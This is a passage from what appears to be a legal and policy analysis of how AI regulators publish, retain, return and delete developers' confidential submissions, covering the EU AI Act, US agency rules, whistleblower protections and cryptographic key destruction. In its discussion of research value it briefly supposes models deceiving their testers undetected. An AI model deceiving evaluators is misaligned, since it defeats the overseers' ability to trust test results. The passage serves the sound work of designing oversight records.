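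Delaying publication works for commercial secrets if officials set the release date in advance. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the public officers law* (2026), introduced in April 2026, would make companies re-apply periodically to keep their records secret. That would shift the work to the company, which would have to decide whether a five-year-old document is still worth protecting. The bill suits records that a company has asked an agency to withhold, but it would probably do little for the RAISE Act's incident reports, which are exempt without an application. Officials would still have to check each document for hazardous material before releasing it.

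### Does publication take a company's property?

A developer may argue that the government can't publish the developer's trade secrets without paying for them. In the United States, the Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use. The developer could claim that publication is such a taking because it permanently destroys the trade secret.

The argument assumes that the company had good reason to expect secrecy, which depends largely on what the government told it beforehand. California law currently exempts AI developers' incident reports from public requests. If legislators repealed the exemption in 2029 and published all the old reports, a developer that filed one today could fairly complain that it had written frankly because of a promise the state later broke.

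The same developer has a much weaker complaint about the risk summary it must publish when it releases a new model, because it knew about that duty before the release and could redact real secrets. The Justice Department's reading of Exemption 4 supports this distinction, since a company has a weaker claim to confidentiality if the government indicated at the time of submission that it would publish the information.

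A regulator that wants more openness should therefore apply new publication rules only to documents it receives after announcing the rules. For example, if New York's office decides in 2028 to publish accounts of what went wrong in each incident, developers can write those accounts for a public audience, and the earlier reports can stay under the old terms.

Advance notice doesn't justify every disclosure requirement. If a large state required developers to publish their training recipes in order to do business there, they would have fair notice but little real choice, because keeping the secret would mean losing the market. The more valuable the secret, the stronger the public reason for releasing it has to be.

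In the EU, the property argument has a less certain legal basis. Margoni and King explain that scholars and courts have connected trade secrets with the right to property, the right to privacy and the freedom to conduct a business, without settling on one. Margoni and King want the Court of Justice to confirm that a disclosure required by EU law can't be misappropriation. A developer could then no longer claim that a lawful publication was misappropriation, but it could still argue that the law behind the publication was disproportionate.

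### When an employee publishes

An employee may release the information before the regulator has made a decision. Trade secret law sometimes allows this. Article 5 of the EU's trade secrets directive protects people who reveal misconduct in the public interest, as well as some disclosures made to workers' representatives or to protect another legitimate interest. The AI Act refers to the same article. According to Margoni and King, the Act's duty to protect trade secrets doesn't apply in those cases, so an authority can't treat the duty as absolute.

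The exception defeats a trade secret claim, but it doesn't necessarily protect the employee from dismissal or prosecution under another law. It is also unclear how far the exception covers AI safety concerns. An engineer who thinks a lawful model is too dangerous to release is expressing a professional judgement, and a court might not accept that as wrongdoing.

California's law is more precise about who may speak and to whom. It protects employees who work on safety risks if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the AI law. They may tell the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem, but the law doesn't list journalists.

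If a company punishes an employee who reported to one of these recipients, and she shows that her report was a contributing factor, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. The court can also order the company to pay her legal fees. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it a monthly update on the investigation.

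New York's law has no whistleblower protections of its own, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out. An engineer there would have to rely on more general laws.

Leaving journalists off California's list makes sense for a log that contains a working attack, because the Attorney General can act on the log without spreading it. The omission is harder to defend when officials receive a credible report and do nothing. The report is exempt from public requests, the annual summary will mention it only anonymously, and the employee has no special protection if she then goes to the press. California could extend protection to her after a fixed period, perhaps 90 days without a response, provided that she leaves out anything that would help an attacker.

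## How long material is kept, and when it is returned or deleted

A regulator that has finished with a developer's file has four options. It can *return* the file to whoever submitted it, or *delete* its own copy. It can *archive* the file, moving it out of daily use for long-term preservation and perhaps eventual publication. Or it can *seal* the file, keeping it but requiring special permission, such as a court order, to open it.

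A regulator that returns a developer's hard disk may still have the developer's secrets, because officials may have copied the disk when it arrived. Deleting the copy removes those secrets from the regulator's files, but it also removes evidence that someone may need later.

### When the purpose ends

Article 78(2) of the AI Act requires authorities to delete data as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it, in accordance with applicable EU or national law. The Act doesn't specify when that need ends, and the European Commission's procedural rules contain no procedure for returning or deleting a developer's documents.

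An information request has to state its purpose, which helps determine how long the material should be kept. Suppose the Commission asks for security plans to check whether a developer protected one model's weights against theft. Once officials conclude that the protection was adequate, they shouldn't keep the plans for possible use in a different investigation. If the stated purpose had been only "to monitor compliance with the AI Act", it could last as long as the Act does. A developer that receives such a vague request should ask for a narrower one, which it could cite years later when asking for deletion.

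The Commission may still need the file after closing a case, because Article 6 of the procedural rules lets it reopen the case. It can do this if, for example, the developer breaks binding commitments, the systemic risks change significantly, or the decision to close the case rested on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. If officials deleted the developer's answers when they closed the case, they would lose the evidence they need to show that those answers were misleading.

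Reviewing the file when the case closes would be better than keeping all of it for as long as the Commission can still impose a fine. Officials could keep the developer's written answers and the passages that support them, and delete material such as source code that played no part in the decision. The Commission could argue that it needs every file for that whole period, but this reading goes too far, since it would let officials keep nearly everything for at least five years, even after finding nothing wrong.

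### A timeline for one investigation

Suppose a developer's safeguards are inadequate until it repairs them on 1 March 2027. Under Article 10, the Commission then has five years to impose a fine. If the Commission requests the developer's test report and log on 1 September 2028, a new five-year period starts. Requesting access to a model, inviting the developer to a structured dialogue or opening proceedings also restarts the period.

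| Date | What happens | What the Commission could delete | What it should keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The violation ends and the first five years begin | Unrelated material it no longer needs | Any incident report about the safeguards |
| 1 September 2028 | The request restarts the five years | Duplicates and files on other models, once the reply arrives | The report, the log and the correspondence |
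| About 1 September 2033 | The five years end, if the Commission has taken no further step | The report and the log | A record of the deletion, and anything another open case needs |
| About 1 March 2037 | The ten-year ceiling ends any remaining chance of a fine | Everything it kept only for a possible fine | Evidence for any other pending lawsuit |

The dates are approximate because each period begins on the next working day. Since 1 September 2028 is a Friday, the new period would start on Monday 4 September.

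The ceiling matters only if the Commission keeps taking new steps. Without it, a further request in August 2033 would extend the period to August 2038, but with it the period ends in March 2037. If the developer had never repaired its safeguards, neither the five-year period nor the ceiling would have started, and nobody could yet calculate a deletion date.

An appeal changes how long the Commission keeps documents. If the Commission fines the developer in July 2030 and the developer sues on 1 August, the Commission has to keep the documents it cited. It should also keep those it didn't cite, because the developer may argue that one of them would have helped its defence. Under the UPS judgment, a company may have to prove very little to win on such a point. The Commission also needs its requests, receipts and redaction decisions so that it can show it followed the procedure.

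The limitation period stops running while the case is in court. Suppose the last step that restarted the period was on 1 August 2029, the lawsuit began a year later, and the judges annulled the fine on 1 August 2035 because of a procedural mistake. The Commission would then have four years left, until August 2039, to correct the mistake and impose the fine again. The ceiling would also move by five years, to March 2042. The log of a test run in 2027 could therefore still be necessary evidence 12 years later.

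If the judges uphold the fine, the Commission has five years to enforce it, and enforcement steps restart that period. But collecting the money requires only the decision and the payment records, so officials could delete the log as soon as the appeal is over.

Outside experts should delete their copies much earlier. An expert who finishes an evaluation in 2029 no longer needs the log, even if the Commission does, and can read the Commission's copy if a judge later asks about the work. The rules are less clear for the outside lawyers and experts in a developer's confidentiality ring. The Commission decides how long they have access, but only those who later take a job with the developer or another company in the same markets have to give an assurance that their access has ended. The Commission should ask all of them to confirm in writing that they have destroyed their notes.

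### Returning originals in the United States

The two American statutes that let companies inspect what they handed over also let them get it back. In Justice Department antitrust investigations, the U.S. Code entitles a company to its documents, on written request, when the resulting case is over or if nobody starts a case within a reasonable time after officials finish analysing the evidence. The FTC's statute, *§ 57b–2* of the Code, sets nearly the same conditions. Neither statute defines a "reasonable time", so an agency can delay a return by continuing its analysis.

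Both agencies may keep the copies they made and anything that became part of a case record. The Justice Department may also keep copies that a company supplied instead of originals. The FTC's statute has no such provision, so a company may be able to get those copies back.

Suppose a developer gives the FTC a hard disk containing its evaluation logs. Officials copy the logs to a server and submit 40 pages as evidence. When the case ends, the developer can get the disk back, but the FTC may keep the server copy and the 40 pages. Return was more useful in 1962, when Congress passed the antitrust statute, because a company that handed over paper files might have had no other copy. A developer that uploads digital logs usually still has them and would gain more from deletion, which these return provisions don't require.

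The FTC's rule on returns is § 4.12, which comes after the Federal Trade Commission's *§ 4.11* (2010) in the federal regulations. It applies to anyone who has submitted material, including those who did so voluntarily. A company can ask for its material at any time, but the agency won't return it, or promise to, until the matter has ended, so a developer can't negotiate a return date before volunteering its logs. The FTC gives up its own copies only in extraordinary circumstances, when the public interest requires it. LegalFix's *Disposition of documents submitted to the Commission*, a later copy of the rule, has the same wording.

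The European Commission could also help with deletion, at little cost, by adopting the American FTC's practice of putting a named custodian in charge of the material. FTC officials who borrow material for a case have to return it to the custodian unless it has become evidence. If the custodian leaves, the agency has to appoint a successor promptly and tell the company who it is, so even years later the company knows whom to ask and one person knows where the material should be.

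Returning documents to the submitter works badly when the submitter is a whistleblower. If an employee sends the FTC her employer's log, § 4.12 treats her as the submitter, so she could ask for it back. Returning it to her would put the company's secrets back on her computer, and sending it to the company might reveal who leaked it. The agency should delete or seal the log.

### Public archives

Archive law can require officials to keep records that a developer wants them to delete. Governments preserve records so that courts, citizens and historians can see what officials did and why. If the AI Office fined a company €15 million and then destroyed all the evidence, nobody could later judge whether the fine was fair.

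Under § 4.12, FTC staff review any material they haven't returned, including the agency's own copies. They then apply the Federal Records Act, the general law on government records, and preserve material that documents the agency's decisions and operations or contains valuable information. They dispose of the rest under the National Archives' rules. Staff might well preserve a log that supported an important fine, but probably not the settings of an unrelated training run.

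A request from the public can also delay a deletion. J. J. Keller's *Maintenance of files* (2026) reproduces a rule of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for workplace discrimination. The agency must keep any record requested under the Freedom of Information Act until the request and any appeal or court case are over. If an AI regulator with the same rule planned to delete a log on 1 March and a journalist requested it on 27 February, the regulator would have to keep the log until the dispute ended, even if it expected to win. A rival could use this rule to make the government hold a developer's secrets for longer, though it would gain little unless the log leaked.

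The European Commission keeps some files permanently and others for a set period, according to its *Document management policy*, and opens its historical archives to the public after 30 years. Each department assesses which categories of files to send to those archives and which to eliminate, according to EUR-Lex's *Managing European Commission records and archives*. *Article 21 Basic principles*, part of an EU measure on classified documents, applies the Commission's common retention list to classified files too. Officials eventually eliminate these files, keep a sample or transfer them to the archives.

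The Commission's retention list changes over time. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, published an entry on the latest update in March, *Fourth revision of the Commission Common Retention List* (2026). An AI developer should ask which category of the list will apply to its file, because the category may matter more than any general assurance about confidentiality.

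The AI Act's deletion duty applies "in accordance with" other EU and national law, but it's unclear whether this means that archive rules determine how officials delete a file or that they can require officials to keep it. The first reading is better for evaluation logs, because an internal retention list shouldn't cancel a duty in an EU regulation. Legislation on historical archives might carry more weight.

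The Commission could largely satisfy both duties by archiving its account of the case and deleting most of the developer's evidence. A historian in 2063 would learn a lot from the decision, the arguments on both sides and a neutral summary of the tests. Few historians would need all million log entries. The Commission would still have to check what it archives for hazardous material, which may remain dangerous after 30 years.

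### What developers must keep themselves

A regulator could delete its copy sooner if it could rely on the developer to keep the original. Developers' existing duties to keep records help with formal documents, but much less with logs.

When a developer redacts a published document, California's SB 53 requires it to keep the unredacted information for five years. The law doesn't specify when the five years begin, but the natural starting point is the date of publication. On that reading, a developer that published a report on 1 March 2027 could destroy the redacted passages about 18 months before the September 2033 date in the timeline. The duty also doesn't cover evaluation logs that the developer never published.

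The Illinois General Assembly set the same five-year period for redacted information in SB 315. In the engrossed version of the bill, a developer must also keep the unredacted audit report "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". An audit covers the company's compliance as a whole, so "a frontier model", read literally, means any frontier model the company has deployed. A company that always has one in use could therefore never destroy any of its audit reports. Legislators may have meant only the models that a particular audit covered.

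The EU's longest duty to keep AI documentation applies to high-risk systems, such as certain software for screening job applicants. Under the rule, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*, providers must keep the technical documentation, the records of their quality management system and several approval documents available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. The duty starts on 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for others, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18*. It doesn't cover general-purpose models, although many high-risk systems will use one.

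Even a ten-year duty to keep documentation can be too short, because it runs from the system's release, while the Commission's time limit for imposing fines runs from the end of a violation. If a similar duty applied to a general-purpose model released in January 2028 whose safeguards remained inadequate until January 2032, the developer could discard its documentation in 2038, but the Commission might be able to impose a fine until 2042.

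Before deleting its copy, a regulator should therefore check that the developer must keep the same document for at least as long as the regulator may need it, and must hand it over again on request. A published safety framework will often meet both conditions, but a raw log usually won't unless the developer specifically promises to keep it. The Commission could ask for such a promise when it negotiates binding commitments with a developer, because it can reopen the case if the developer breaks a commitment. The regulator should also keep a hash of the document, which would show whether the developer later supplied a different version but couldn't be used to recover a lost file.

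### Why deletion is hard to prove

A regulator can't prove that it has no copies of a developer's file by showing an empty folder. On many computers, deleting a file removes only the record of where its contents are stored, and the contents stay on the disk until other data overwrites them.

Backups last even longer. Suppose the Commission makes a backup at the end of every month and keeps each one for a year. If an official deletes the log on 1 September 2033, the 31 August backup will still contain it until the end of August 2034. If the system fails before then and a technician restores that backup, the log will reappear on the server, perhaps without anyone noticing.

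Other copies have different names or formats. An investigator may have pasted the best scores into a memo, and an expert may have a copy on a university server. If officials trained a program to sort log entries, the program may have memorised some of them. The Commission's final decision, which it has to preserve, may quote the most damaging passage. Staff will also remember some of what they read.

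An authority can make deletion much easier by recording every copy of a file from the day the file arrives. If the authority starts looking for copies only when a developer asks for deletion, it will probably miss some.

### Certificates, keys and independent checks

The simplest proof of deletion is a certificate, a signed statement of what an official destroyed, when and how. The Commission could adapt the sample elimination notes and destruction reports in its preservation manual (European Commission, 2010). A useful certificate would identify each file by its hash and list anything kept, such as "one backup until 31 August 2034" or "two paragraphs quoted in the final decision". A certificate makes a named official responsible, but it doesn't show that the official found every copy.

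Destroying an encryption key offers stronger protection against forgotten backups. It works like this:

1. When the log arrives, the regulator creates a random key, *K*, for that file alone and encrypts the log before making any backup.
2. It stores the encrypted log and its backups on ordinary servers, and the key on a separate device that doesn't allow anyone to copy it.
3. When the need for the log ends, it erases *K*. Every encrypted copy becomes unreadable at once, including those on old tapes.

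A thief has no practical way to guess a 256-bit key. Because each file has its own key, the regulator can destroy the log's key and keep the report. Destroying a key doesn't affect unencrypted extracts, printouts or copies that someone made while the file was open. It also fails if anyone has secretly kept a copy of the key.

The regulator can reduce that last risk by splitting the key, *K*, between itself and an independent body. The regulator generates a random string, *A*, as long as the key, and calculates *B* = *K* ⊕ *A*. The ⊕ operation compares two strings bit by bit and gives 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. The regulator keeps *A*, gives *B* to the other body and erases *K*. Neither *A* nor *B* alone reveals anything about the key, but *A* ⊕ *B* restores it.

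After that, destroying either part is enough to make the log unreadable. If each holder independently had a 10% chance (an invented figure) of secretly or accidentally keeping its part, the whole key would survive only 1% of the time. But splitting the key also raises the risk of losing evidence too early. If each holder independently had a 1% chance of losing its part during the investigation, the chance of losing the log would be 1 − 0.99², or nearly 2%.

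According to EUR-Lex, the Commission must keep its records readable for authorised staff throughout the storage period. Destroying a record's decryption key before that period ends would therefore break the rule, just as destroying a paper file would.

An independent inspector could check the deletion without reading the log. The inspector could search the regulator's systems for files with the same hash, compare the access records with the certificate and try restoring an old backup. However, a hash search finds only exact copies, so it would miss a watermarked version, a memo containing extracts or a log saved in a different format.

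Sampling can also miss retained copies. If a regulator has 200 storage locations and an inspector checks 50 at random, the inspector has a 25% chance of finding a copy kept in only one location. If five locations contain copies, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 77%. Such inspections will usually expose a careless office, but they can't assure a developer that its own file is gone.

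The regulator should destroy the encryption key for a valuable log and issue a certificate that lists the remaining extracts. An inspector could check a few such deletions each year. A certificate alone is enough for an ordinary compliance letter.

### What early deletion would lose

Early deletion lowers the risk of a leak and may encourage developers to submit more detailed documents. The AI Act's wording also supports early deletion.

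But some harm becomes visible only years later. Suppose a hospital's software fails in 2036, and investigators suspect a hidden fault in a 2027 model that several companies had built into their products. The developer's test logs from 2027 might show whether the fault was present then and what triggered it. If the Commission deleted its copy in 2033 and the developer has since gone bankrupt, the investigators may have no logs to work from while other hospitals still use the same model.

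Old logs are also useful for research. A scoring program from 2028 might miss signs that a model was deceiving its testers. A better program could find them in 2035, but only if the full transcripts had been kept. Researchers can't rescore a summary such as "no deception found". Without the old logs, they may also mistake a change in testing methods for a change in the models.

A rough calculation helps to compare these interests. Let *q* be the chance that someone will need the log in a given year, *B* the benefit of having it then, *p* the yearly chance of a leak and *V* the damage a leak would cause. Keeping the log for another year is worthwhile if:

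*q* × *B* > *p* × *V*

Suppose, using invented figures, that *q* is 0.5% and *B* is €5 million, so keeping the log is worth €25,000 a year. The chance of a leak is 1% a year. A leak in the first year would cost the developer €10 million, and the cost of a leak would halve each year as the secrets became outdated. The expected loss is €100,000 in the first year, €50,000 in the second, €25,000 in the third and €12,500 in the fourth, so the log is worth keeping from the fourth year on. Although *q* would be especially hard to estimate, the example shows that commercial secrecy is a weaker reason for deleting an old log than a new one.

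But if the log contains a working attack that stays just as dangerous over time, the expected loss remains €100,000 a year, four times the benefit of keeping the log. The regulator should remove the attack and keep the rest, or delete the whole log if it can't separate them.

Under the AI Act, however, a favourable calculation isn't enough to justify keeping a log. If the Commission obtained the log to investigate a suspected violation, general safety research is a different purpose, and the deletion duty has no clear exception for it. The Commission shouldn't describe every request as research to get around this, because it may ask only for data strictly necessary for its task. Legislators could add a narrow exception for logs that document serious incidents or unusual model behaviour, with users' personal data and working attacks removed.

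Sealing would suit such an exception. The regulator would keep the encrypted log, and an independent body would hold part of the key and release it only for an investigation into serious harm or an approved research project. The developer should be able to object before a research project begins, but not to block an urgent safety investigation. The seal should expire on a fixed date and be renewed only for a stated reason. Otherwise, officials could avoid the deletion duty by sealing everything.
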